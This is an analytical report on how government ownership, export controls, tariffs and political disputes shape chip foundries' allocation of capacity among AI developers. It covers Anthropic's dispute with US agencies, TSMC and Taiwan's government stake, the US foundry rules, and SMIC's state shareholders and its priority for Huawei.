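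The dispute could also weaken Anthropic's position as a buyer. The company estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. With less cash to prepay for capacity, it could have to wait longer for it even if every supplier treated it fairly. This effect is probably small at present, since the D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion after the Pentagon excluded it.

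### Samsung's investment and the reported custom chip

Samsung has invested in Anthropic, and press reports have linked the two companies to a custom chip. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic turned to Samsung because of its dispute with the US government. Samsung has been winning orders from other companies that cannot get enough capacity at TSMC, and a custom chip could make Anthropic less dependent on Nvidia. These reasons would be enough for a developer to talk to Samsung even without a political dispute.

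Samsung would also have offered little protection from Hegseth's ban, which made no exception for foreign companies. If Samsung counted as a supplier to the US military, the ban would have covered its investment as well as any chip it made for Anthropic. Samsung has factories in Texas and many American customers, so it has much to lose from a dispute with the US government.

The investment might also lead Samsung to favour Anthropic over rival developers when capacity is short, for the same commercial reason that Nvidia might favour the developers it finances. That preference might help protect Anthropic from political pressure on Samsung, but it would disadvantage developers in which Samsung owns no shares.

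### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July. This action was separate from the supply chain designations, and there is no public evidence that Commerce took it because of the Pentagon's dispute with the company.

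The government restricted what Anthropic could sell, but Anthropic's suppliers remained free to serve it. Still, a supplier that saw the government take a developer's best products off the market for almost three weeks might reasonably expect lower or less predictable demand from that developer. If the supplier then reserved fewer wafers for the developer, that would be an ordinary commercial judgement, but the developer would have lost capacity because of a government decision.

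The same department votes the government's Intel shares and has now shown that it can force an AI developer to withdraw its models. Intel's managers therefore know that a prospective customer may be in dispute with their shareholder.

### Whether a supplier has to sell

Lin's injunction limits what the government may do, but it does not oblige any chipmaker or cloud company to serve Anthropic. Because the First Amendment restrains public officials, a private supplier that dislikes Anthropic's views or wants to avoid trouble can generally decline a new order without violating the amendment. Anthropic could sue a supplier that broke an existing contract, and competition law might help if a dominant company refused to sell in order to weaken a rival. However, neither contract law nor competition law gives an AI developer a general right to buy chips.

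The legal position changes if officials press the supplier to refuse. Lin relied partly on *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about a New York regulator accused of pushing insurers to stop doing business with the gun-rights group. The court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech. If Commerce threatened Intel's export licences unless the company dropped a developer that had criticised the administration, the developer could cite this precedent against Commerce.

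It would first have to find out about the threat. Hegseth announced his ban in a social media post, which gave Anthropic the evidence it needed to challenge him within days. An official who raised the same idea privately with a chipmaker would leave much less evidence, and a chipmaker that guessed what the official wanted and acted on its own would leave almost none.

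## TSMC and the governments of Taiwan and the United States

TSMC had a government shareholder nearly forty years before Intel did. Taiwan's National Development Fund, an investment fund under the cabinet, helped found the company and still has a seat on its board. Yet rivals such as Nvidia and AMD give TSMC their most secret designs. The US government owns no part of TSMC but has had much more effect than Taiwan's on which customers the company may serve.

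### The National Development Fund's stake

The fund holds 6.38% of TSMC, according to the company's *Letter to Shareholders* for 2025. The fund joined the board in December 1986, shortly before TSMC opened, when the government supplied just under half of the capital and the Dutch electronics company Philips more than a quarter. The government has since sold most of its holding, and foreign investors now own most of TSMC.

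The fund's representative, Chun-Hsien Yeh, is a serving minister who also heads Taiwan's economic planning agency. He is one of ten directors, five of whom are American. Seven of the other nine are independent, including Chuan Lin, a former premier who is a senior adviser to Taiwan's president. Lin can count as independent because the legal test mostly concerns ties to the company, not to the government. Even if he and Yeh always voted together, they would have two votes out of ten.

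The fund owns a smaller percentage of TSMC than the US government does of Intel, but it has more say because the US stake is passive. According to TSMC's description of the board's work, Yeh takes part in decisions on capital spending and hears management's quarterly reports on strategy. The board's listed duties don't include dividing wafers among customers. Yeh has a legal duty of loyalty to the company, but he is also a minister who can learn a good deal about future supply from where and when TSMC plans to build.

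Taiwan's government would have a strong interest in TSMC even if it owned no shares. Chang and Kao report chairman C.C. Wei's estimate that TSMC uses nearly 10% of Taiwan's electricity and contributes roughly 25% of its tax revenue. In 2025 the company's income tax was NT$326 billion, about three times the fund's share of the profit. Some of that tax went to other countries, but Taiwan still earns more from taxing TSMC than from owning its shares. The government also controls the power, land and water that new factories need.

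### Why competing customers trusted TSMC

Customers trust TSMC today partly because its ownership is dispersed, so no single shareholder can tell it whom to serve. That cannot explain how the trust began, because Taiwan's government held nearly half the shares when the first customers signed up. But those customers were taking a smaller risk than Nvidia takes now. TSMC's processes were well behind the leaders' at the time, and many chip designers had few other factories to choose from.

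TSMC's promise to sell no chips of its own explains more, because it applied from the start. One small exception is TSMC's stake of about a third in Global UniChip, which designs custom chips for other companies and competes for that work with TSMC customers such as Alchip. Global UniChip is tiny beside TSMC, so TSMC would be foolish to risk its foundry business by favoring it. The promise does not remove political motives, since a foundry with no products of its own can still drop a customer to please a government.

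Having many customers offers limited protection, because a few of them are so large that losing a small AI developer would barely affect TSMC's revenue. Even large customers can lose access. The Chinese technology company Huawei was widely thought to be TSMC's second-largest customer in 2019, with about 14% of revenue. In May 2020 the US government extended its export rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and ended shipments that September. Other customers filled the gap, and TSMC's revenue still grew by a quarter that year.

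TSMC's dependence on its reputation is probably the best of the explanations, since customers have to commit to a foundry years ahead. Losing Huawei as a customer did little harm to that reputation, presumably because other customers could see that TSMC had no choice. But concern for its reputation deters TSMC only from favouritism that customers can detect, and it is a weaker deterrent when the factories are full and unhappy customers have nowhere else to go.

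Taiwan's government has its own reasons to protect that reputation. If customers left TSMC, the government would lose tax revenue, and foreign governments might care less about the island's security. This may be why its stake in the company has caused so little trouble. An owner that depended less on TSMC's success might behave differently.

### The 2021 requests for car chips and customer data

Carmakers in several countries halted production in early 2021 because they could not get enough chips. They had cut their orders at the start of the pandemic, and electronics companies had taken the capacity. In January, Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart, Wang Mei-hua, asking for her help with TSMC. The United States, Japan and the European Union made similar requests. Wang's ministry raised the matter with TSMC and other Taiwanese foundries.

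After governments asked it to, TSMC agreed to give car chips priority. It moved some capacity to them, sped their wafers through its factories and planned to raise its output of microcontrollers, the simple control chips that carmakers lacked, by 60% from 2020. Carmakers' new orders would have led to some of this increase even without the governments' requests.

The change had little effect on other customers. Car chips brought in only about 3% of TSMC's revenue in 2020 and mostly used older processes, so they did not compete with the most advanced processors for capacity. If a government asked for 3-nanometre wafers today, TSMC would have to take them from another customer, quite possibly an AI chip designer.

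The fund's shares probably made no difference. The request came through the economics ministry, which also approached other foundries, and Germany had no stake in TSMC. But the episode shows why a government might want influence over who gets chips. In the same weeks, Taiwan was asking Germany for help obtaining Covid vaccines. Each government knew what the other needed, though no evidence of a bargain has emerged.

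The US government asked for information instead. In September 2021 the Commerce Department sent the chip industry a voluntary questionnaire about inventories, orders, delivery times, and each product's three largest customers and their shares of sales. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she had other tools if companies did not cooperate. TSMC replied just before the November deadline and said it had disclosed no data on specific customers. Outsiders can't verify that because part of the reply was confidential. If the statement is accurate, TSMC withheld the information its customers cared about most and faced no known penalty.

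### Sophgo and Huawei

Commerce now gets some of that information by law because of a discovery in October 2024. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators, four years after the export ban. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote in a 2026 letter that the die got there through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered roughly $500 million of wafers as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei. Commerce put the company on a trade blacklist in January 2025.

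TSMC had relied largely on what its customer told it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, explains how a foundry can be deceived. Its contracts may forbid it to analyse a customer's design file, and it may not be able to judge a chip's performance from the file even if it does. The customer can also take unpackaged dies and have another company join them into a more powerful chip. The confidentiality that honest customers want therefore makes it harder for a foundry to detect a customer that is lying.

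In August 2026 TSMC still faced a possible $1 billion penalty, according to Moolenaar's letter, and had cut ties with other firms over similar concerns. A foundry in that position has good reason to turn away any customer it cannot vouch for.

### How the foundry rules work

The January 2025 rule relies on what a foundry can measure itself. Foundries must presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a newer one, is a restricted data-centre chip. The presumption covers nearly every modern processor, including those in phones. Unless a foundry can overcome it, the foundry must treat the chip as an AI accelerator and may need an export licence.

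The original rule allowed two ways of doing so. The first is to certify that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry can do this if it packages the chip outside China and other embargoed countries, and so can a packaging company on an approved list. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Large AI accelerators have far more transistors than this, so they cannot qualify this way.

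The second depends on who designed the chip. The US government has vetted "approved" designers and accepts their own statements of how powerful their chips are. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and the start-up Cerebras, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. "Authorised" designers, whose status is temporary, must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no parent company in China or another embargoed country, and agree to give the foundry information that it passes on to Commerce.

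Every quarter, the foundry reports each authorised designer's name and address, the names of its restricted products and the number sold. It also fills in a vetting form that covers whether the designer is a genuine business, whether it or anyone else in the deal is on a US blacklist, and whether there are warning signs, such as a customer that seems to be overpaying. Approved designers are exempt from these reports.

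A designer applies to the bureau for approval with details of its ownership and records. A committee of several government departments considers its compliance history, its ability to prevent diversion and its relationships with American and foreign companies. The committee can later suspend or revoke the approval.

### The rules since November 2026

For a time it was unclear whether the rule was fully in force. Its worldwide licence requirement had first appeared in a separate measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce that measure. Moolenaar worried that foundries might conclude they could ignore both rules, though as far as he knew TSMC had kept following the foundry rule.

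Commerce settled the question with a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule and gave the foundry controls their own licence requirement, which applies wherever the chip is going. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also closed the transistor-count route to designers from certain countries, including China and five that Washington considers likely transit points for smuggled chips: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The table shows the current rules, excluding licences that may be needed because of a chip's destination.

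| Designer | AI accelerator | Smaller chip at 16 nanometres or below |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | No licence | No licence |
| Authorised | No licence, but the foundry reports each quarter | No licence |
| Neither, and based or owned in China, Singapore or another listed country | Licence | Licence |
| Neither, and from elsewhere | Licence | No licence if the foundry or an approved packager certifies the transistor count |

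TSMC immediately began halting some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers get US licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). That will leave Chinese designers mostly with 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it knew of the rules and would comply where they applied.

Some customers outside China are reportedly waiting too. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had paused several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked whether the shipments complied. A source quoted in the article expected delays for chip developers worldwide and particular harm to start-ups in Asia. TSMC had not confirmed the pause, and the reports did not say how long it would last or how many shipments it affected,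 as The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) points out. If the reports are right, this is the clearest known case of TSMC treating customers differently because of a government.

### What the rules mean for a new AI chip designer

The rules are hardest on chip designers in countries whose companies cannot be authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israel, which is one of these countries and has many chip designers. An Israeli company that lacks approval now needs a licence for every AI accelerator that a foreign foundry makes for it. TSMC has little reason to hold wafers for the company while it waits for a licence, because other customers would take them immediately.

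A start-up in an eligible country can begin work with TSMC as an authorised designer, but it may not keep that status for long. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for seeking full approval from 13 April to 31 December. After that date, only designers that have applied can be authorised, and their status lapses 180 days after the application. A company that applied on the last day would have until the end of June 2027. Designing an advanced chip and bringing it into production usually takes years, so the company would have to commit to TSMC before it knew whether it could ship the chip.

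The bureau needed more time to process applications, according to S&P Global. That is a reasonable ground for an extension, but it also means that a designer could lose its status only because officials were slow. A new company also has little compliance history to show officials. When the committee drew up the first list, it also considered whether companies had long been buying advanced chips, which favoured established ones.

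Newcomers also get less confidentiality. Commerce receives their product names and sales every quarter but gets no such reports on Nvidia or Google. US law protects this kind of information from public disclosure, but the department that receives it owns shares in Intel, which competes with some of the newcomers. There is no evidence that anyone has passed the information on.

The approval process could disadvantage a developer out of favour in Washington. The Defense Department sits on the committee, and under the bureau's procedure for such lists, adding a company takes a unanimous vote. If Anthropic applied as the designer of its own accelerator, the department that labelled it a supply chain risk could block or at least delay its approval. Anthropic might avoid this by working with an approved company such as Broadcom, if that company counted as the designer. It could also argue in court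 that a refusal was retaliation. There is no sign so far that officials have used the list in this way, and the list serves a serious purpose in keeping chips from Huawei.

### Taiwan's limits on moving new processes abroad

Taiwan restricts where TSMC may use its newest technology. The government reviews companies' large investments abroad and can refuse them on security grounds. In late 2025 officials described their policy as "N-2", meaning that factories abroad must stay at least two generations behind the most advanced process in Taiwan. They had previously described a gap of one generation.

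The gap depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC's 2-nanometre process will have two successors, A16 and A14. TSMC describes A14, which it plans to introduce in 2028, as a full step forward, while A16 mainly changes how power reaches the transistors. If Taiwan counts both, 2-nanometre production could move to Arizona once A14 is running in Taiwan. If it counts only A14, the move would have to wait until the process after A14 is running there.

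The policy treats all TSMC's customers alike, so it does not breach merchant neutrality. But it means that any AI developer that wants the newest chips must have them made in Taiwan, whatever it thinks of the risk of a Chinese attack. Taiwan has reason to want this, because foreign governments may do more to defend the island while they depend on its factories. The government pursues the policy through Taiwan's laws and has not needed the fund's votes.

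### The tariff quota in the trade deal

The US government, by contrast, wants TSMC to move more of its production to the United States. Under the trade deal of January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the country, including $100 billion that TSMC had already committed. Hunnicutt reports in *U.S. and Taiwan reach trade deal* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to move to the United States and said that companies that did not build there would probably face a 100% tariff.

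In return, chipmakers that build in the United States get a tariff-free import quota. The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs* puts the quota at 2.5 times a new factory's planned capacity during construction and 1.5 times its actual output afterwards. The owner of a factory planned for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 once the factory reached full output. Because the quota shrinks when a factory opens, a company that wants to keep importing as much tariff-free has to start building another.

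Bernstein analyst Mark Li calculated that all TSMC's exports from Taiwan would be tariff-free once 40% of its capacity was in the United States, since 1.5 times 40% is 60%, the share it would still make elsewhere. In practice, TSMC would need less American capacity because many of its chips never go to the United States. If American buyers took half of its output, 20% would be enough.

Imports above the quota would be charged a reduced rate, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan says it will lead ‘democratic’ high-tech supply chain with US* (2026). In the same article, Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said the general tariff on chips was still undecided. Later, in July, Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026) reported a new 10% US duty on some Taiwanese goods, though the rate could change again.

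If the United States imposed a broad chip tariff and the quota ran short, someone would have to decide whose chips entered tariff-free. TSMC earns the quota, so it might be able to divide it among its customers, and a developer left out would pay more for the same chip. US officials could also press for particular companies to get priority. Outsiders would find this new kind of allocation decision as hard to check as the existing ones.

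The pressure seems to have had some effect. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its American plans, for a total of $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the trade deal, while TSMC has said it bases its investments on market conditions and customers' needs. Both explanations could be true, since most of TSMC's largest customers are American and want more than it can make. Lutnick expected Taiwan to announce another $20–30 billion in September, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026).

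Washington also influences how TSMC allocates wafers through the export licences of TSMC's customers. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), Nvidia's sales of certain AI chips to China must not delay American customers' orders. Nvidia can meet this condition only if TSMC supplies it with enough wafers.

### Whether US shares in TSMC would matter

In August 2025, while the Commerce Department was turning Intel's grants into shares, The Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC's executives had discussed returning the company's US subsidies if Washington asked for a stake. An official told the newspaper that the government was not seeking shares in companies that were increasing their American investment, such as TSMC. No request for a stake in TSMC has become public since.

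TSMC could afford to refuse because the $6.6 billion in grants that Commerce had awarded it was only about 2.5% of what it now plans to spend in the United States. Intel, by contrast, badly needed its grants. The money would have bought well under 1% of TSMC, much less than Taiwan's fund owns. TSMC was ready to give up billions of dollars to avoid so small a shareholder, which suggests that it feared the reaction of its customers or of Taiwan, or expected the US government to ask for more later.

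TSMC's history gives little support to the idea that government shareholding is the main danger. If Taiwan's fund sold its whole stake, the government would lose a minister's seat on the board and his view of the company's plans, but keep its control over investment abroad. The US government owned no TSMC shares when it caused the loss of Huawei as a customer, imposed the foundry rules and threatened tariffs. Only the 2021 request for car chips reached TSMC through its government shareholder, and the ministry that made it also asked other foundries.

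Regulation and ownership are harder to separate now that the US government owns part of Intel, TSMC's competitor. The Commerce Department writes the foundry rules, helps decide which designers to approve and can fine TSMC over its work for Sophgo. The rules cover exports, so they generally do not apply to chips that Intel makes, packages and delivers within the United States. TSMC's Arizona factories have the same advantage, but TSMC still does most of its advanced packaging in Taiwan. A designer waiting for approval might therefore switch to Intel, and the government's Intel shares would then gain value.

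## SMIC and the supply of AI chips in China

Chinese designers of AI accelerators used to rely mainly on TSMC and Samsung to make their chips. US export controls have largely stopped this, so most now depend on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry. It is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces processors on a 7-nanometre-class process, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. State bodies own stakes in SMIC and in the companies that run its factories. Officials also reportedly help decide which AI chip designers get its advanced wafers, and no such report has emerged about Intel or TSMC.

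### State shareholders in SMIC

SMIC's shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai. Its largest shareholder is China Information and Communication Technology Group (CICT), a state-owned telecoms equipment company, which held 14.97% at the end of 2025, according to SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026). The second-largest is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It was set up in September 2014, has the Ministry of Finance as one of its shareholders and invests mainly in wafer manufacturing, according to Hua Hong Semiconductor's *2025 Annual Report*. Two later funds, known as its second and third phases, are legally separate companies.

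The annual report puts the Big Fund's stake at 9.25%, but this includes 357 million shares that SMIC had promised but not yet issued. Without them, the fund held 4.79%. SMIC issued the shares in June 2026, and at the end of that month CICT held 13.50% and the Big Fund held 6.80%, according to SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026). The Big Fund's second phase and several smaller state-owned investors bring the total state holding to about 23%.

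SMIC says it has no controlling shareholder because no single holder owns 30% of the shares or nominates half of the board. That is accurate for each state body separately, but four of the nine directors hold or recently held senior posts at CICT, the Big Fund or its management company. The chairman, Liu Xunfeng, used to be Communist Party secretary of a Shanghai chemicals group. The state therefore has a much stronger presence on SMIC's board than on TSMC's, where Taiwan's fund has one of ten seats.

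### Why a stake in one factory can matter more

SMIC runs some of its factories through subsidiaries that it owns jointly with state funds. At the end of 2025, outside partners' stakes in these subsidiaries made up $13.6 billion of the group's $35.0 billion in equity. The most important subsidiary is probably Semiconductor Manufacturing South China (SMSC) in Shanghai, which is widely thought to have SMIC's most advanced production lines.

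| Owner | Share of SMIC (June 2026) | Share of SMSC (under a December 2025 agreement) |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | – | 41.6% |
| Big Fund, all phases | 8.3% | 32.6% |
| Two Shanghai chip funds | None disclosed | 19.2% |
| CICT | 13.5% | None |
| Other state-owned investors named by SMIC | 1.6% | None |
| Everyone else | 76.7% | 6.6% |

If SMSC earned an extra $100 million, the Big Fund would be entitled to $32.6 million directly and another $3.4 million through its SMIC shares. If a factory that SMIC owned outright earned the same amount, the fund's share would be only $8.3 million. The fund therefore has a much stronger financial interest in SMSC than its SMIC shares alone suggest.

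A partner in a factory also helps decide how large it becomes. The December agreement raised SMSC's registered capital from $6.5 billion to $10.1 billion, with the Big Fund's third phase contributing about $840 million of the increase. An investor that can refuse the next increase can influence which process the factory expands, and therefore which designers it can serve. Shareholders in the parent company seldom vote on such specific decisions. The Big Fund has cut its holding of SMIC's Hong Kong-listed shares by almost two-thirds since the start of 2025, so it seems to be moving some of its money from the parent to the factories.

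The funds' rights have limits. SMIC appoints most of SMSC's directors, who can veto certain important decisions, and SMIC mentions no right for the funds to choose customers. The Big Fund can still follow SMSC's plans closely because Huang Dengshan, a vice-president of the fund and former finance ministry official, sits on the boards of both companies.

In Beijing, state money has instead moved from another subsidiary into SMIC itself. The Big Fund and four Beijing investors owned 49% of Semiconductor Manufacturing North China until June 2026, when SMIC bought their holdings with new shares in itself. The 357 million shares promised to the Big Fund are part of that payment. SMIC's shareholder list alone would show state ownership rising, although the funds had only exchanged their stake in the subsidiary for a stake in the parent.

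### What the OECD found about chip subsidies

A state that buys shares in a chipmaker may also be subsidising it, if it accepts a lower return than a private investor would. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has tried to measure such subsidies. According to its *Measuring distortions in international markets*, 21 large chip companies received more than $50 billion of government support between 2014 and 2018. All of them had help with research or investment, but cheap loans and equity were concentrated in one jurisdiction, which TechNode (2019) identifies as China.

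The OECD used the companies' public accounts, and its sample covered about two-thirds of the world chip market. Samsung and Intel received about as much support as some Chinese companies, but much less relative to their sales. The OECD's later policy brief, *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies*, describes a sharp rise in chip subsidies in most regions since 2020, with Chinese companies still receiving the most relative to revenue.

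The latest figures cover manufacturing more broadly. The OECD's *Industrial subsidies hit USD 108 billion and reshape global competition* (2026) reports that Chinese companies received three to eight times as much in subsidies as competitors in OECD countries between 2005 and 2024. It attributes to subsidies 60% of the market share gained by expanding Chinese companies, compared with 22% for expanding companies worldwide. The data come from 525 companies in 15 industries, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *China's Rise as No. 2 Economic Power Has Created Worldwide Industrial Subsidies*, so the 60% is not an estimate for chips.

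According to the OECD, the newer database counts grants, tax concessions and cheap borrowing. It leaves out cheap equity, which is how the Big Fund supports SMIC, so it probably understates the support SMIC receives. Neither study covers who received the chips. The subsidies help explain how SMIC can keep building on a gross margin of 21%, far below TSMC's, but a subsidised foundry could still treat all its customers alike.

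### How many advanced chips SMIC can make

Estimates of China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ by more than a factor of two. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls this estimate conservative. But the whole country was producing fewer than 20,000, presumably also per month, according to two people cited in Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output to meet AI demand*. The government's target is 100,000 within one to two years.

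The two figures may measure different things. SemiAnalysis counts what the factories could process, while Nikkei's sources described output, which is lower when machines are idle or engineers are still adjusting them. The two sources may also define "advanced" differently. Still, the gap is too large to treat either figure as reliable.

Yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, adds more uncertainty. SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses for its finest circuits, so it prints such circuits with older machines in more steps, and each extra step can introduce defects. If a wafer holds 70 large AI dies, a 20% yield gives 14 working dies and a 40% yield gives 28. Doubling the yield would therefore give a designer as many more working dies as doubling its wafers.

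SMIC does not publish its yields. Its gross margin fell from 22.0% to 19.2% in the last quarter of 2025, and TrendForce's *SMIC Posts Record $9.3B in 2025 Sales* (2026) cites reports that poor 7-nanometre yields contributed. But the margin is a weak guide to yields, because SMIC was also recording much more depreciation on new equipment.

Production is also slow. JPMorgan analysts cited in 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* estimated that SMIC needed about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend 910C, one of Huawei's AI accelerators. They expected the chip designer Cambricon to get 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from SMIC in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000, but that SMIC could give it more wafers only by adjusting its commitments to other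 important customers.

### Who gets the wafers

Central and local governments have helped decide how much advanced capacity each chip developer receives, two people with knowledge of the matter told Nikkei Asia. Huawei gets the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, the computer company Sugon, and then others such as Moore Threads and MetaX. Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, does not appear by name in the ranking. SMIC and Huawei did not respond to Nikkei's questions.

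*The impact of the US chip ban is widening* (Yang, 2025) relayed reports in November 2025 that the Chinese government was intervening in SMIC's allocation to put Huawei first. In July 2026, the TMTPost commentary *华为43%，寒武11%* put Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity for the year at 43% and Cambricon's at 11%, which would leave 46% for everyone else. Both the commentary and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) count 15 Chinese AI chip companies on the same production lines.

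Huawei is first in all of these accounts, and Cambricon is second in the two that rank it. The percentages are much less certain than the order. It is also unclear whether Huawei's 43% includes its phone processors, which compete with its accelerators for the same production lines.

SMIC has publicly given a commercial reason for China's share of its sales, which had reached 90.8%. In November 2026 co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said that SMIC had adjusted its capacity because Chinese customers' demand was growing faster than demand overall, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. He did not say how SMIC divides advanced wafers among Chinese designers.

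### Why Huawei comes first

SMIC might give Huawei priority even if the government took no interest in Huawei, because foundries everywhere favour large customers. Huawei had about 23% of China's AI chip market in 2024, according to Bernstein figures cited by Nikkei, while MetaX and Moore Threads had around 1% each. It can also fill production lines with phone processors when it needs fewer accelerators.

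Huawei also works with SMIC on process technology, according to SemiAnalysis, and has reportedly given technical help to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, which is now trying to make advanced chips. Customers that give such help usually get early access to a process. Huawei's designs may also yield better because its engineers know the process well, which would give SMIC a practical reason to allocate more wafers to them. Huawei is building its own factories, which gives SMIC another reason to keep it satisfied.

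US export controls created the shortage by keeping Chinese designers from using foreign foundries and SMIC from buying the best machines. They may also have influenced which designers SMIC supplies first. According to a timeline by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020 and had to develop its chips with SMIC, and their 7-nanometre phone processor was on sale by September 2023. Many other designers kept using TSMC or Samsung for longer and turned to SMIC only when they had to.

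Huawei's stock of older dies from TSMC may have delayed the worst of the competition for SMIC's capacity. SemiAnalysis expected in 2025 that Huawei would use up that stock within nine months. If it did, Huawei would have needed more wafers from SMIC in 2026, just as its rivals were turning to SMIC too.

Huawei's priority at SMIC is weak evidence of state instruction, since its size, engineering and early start could explain it. Nikkei's two sources provide stronger evidence, because they describe governments setting how many wafers each designer gets. Government direction probably affects these amounts, but it is much less clear that Huawei would get fewer wafers without it. A better test would be a case in which a smaller designer offered SMIC more money, or had better yields, and still lost its wafers to Huawei, but no such case has become public.

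The state's shares in SMIC may not matter much, because China's government could pressure a chipmaker even if it owned no part of it. Both central and local governments have demanded that the country's main chipmakers help expand advanced production. Ownership mainly makes such pressure easier, because officials already have colleagues on SMIC's board and state money invested in its factories.

Favouring a few designers can also be reasonable in a shortage. Fifteen companies with small orders would each use scarce wafers on test chips and early production runs with poor yields. If the government wants as much computing power as possible from a fixed number of wafers, it may get more by allocating them to a few designers. This puts newer designers at a disadvantage, because they need to manufacture chips to improve them.

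### Official guidance to buy Chinese chips

The Chinese government also regulates purchases of AI accelerators. Nikkei Asia reported that early in 2026 it was drafting rules on buying Nvidia's H200, which would apply even where the United States allowed the sale. The rules were meant to support Chinese chipmakers while leaving some room for Nvidia. China's restrictions on the H200 later slowed Nvidia's sales there and reduced what the US government could collect from those sales.

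Public buyers face a more established policy called Xinchuang, which promotes Chinese technology in government and other sensitive computer systems. Chinese-designed central processors make up more than 60% of procurement under the programme, according to Donghai Securities. Huawei and Hygon are the leading suppliers. The 60% figure excludes AI accelerators, which both companies also sell.

Private companies are also shifting toward Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Bloomberg Intelligence surveyed 60 Chinese technology executives in June 2026 and found that their companies were spending 30% of their accelerator budgets on Chinese chips and planned to spend 46% over the following year. The survey does not show how much of this shift is due to official guidance and how much to caution. Washington and Beijing have repeatedly changed the rules on Nvidia's chips, so a company might prefer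 a Chinese supplier without being told to.

Guidance of this kind increases demand for SMIC's production lines but cannot increase their output in the short run. This makes production slots more valuable and gives more power to whoever allocates them. If officials influence both what AI developers buy and which chip designers get production slots, they can steer business towards a particular designer without instructing SMIC on its prices or contracts.

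### What the queue means for AI developers

Most AI developers in China notice SMIC's decisions only when their own suppliers deliver late or raise prices. Production takes eight months, so if SMIC cut a chip designer's wafer supply today, the designer's customers would not feel the effect until well into next year.

Huawei's priority at SMIC is a problem for some of these customers because Huawei also runs a cloud business and develops its own AI models. A developer that competes with Huawei must either depend on it for accelerators or buy from designers with lower priority at SMIC. Such developers would risk being shut out of the chip supply even without state involvement, but if officials gave Huawei its priority, a developer would be unlikely to get higher priority by paying SMIC or its own supplier more.

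Alibaba is better protected than most AI developers because it can benefit from two chip designers' wafers. It designs accelerators through T-Head, and its cloud business buys chips from Cambricon and is developing new ones with it. MERICS notes that Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, has used both Alibaba's and Huawei's chips to develop ways of training AI models. A start-up whose software was built for one small designer's accelerators would find it harder to spread its risk, because it would have to adapt that software before using another designer's chips.

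Huawei's priority has not stopped other chip designers from growing. Cambricon's revenue rose 108% to 6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and Moore Threads' rose 147% to 1.74 billion yuan. This growth is evidence that SMIC is not shutting out Huawei's competitors, although both companies might have sold more if they had received more wafers.

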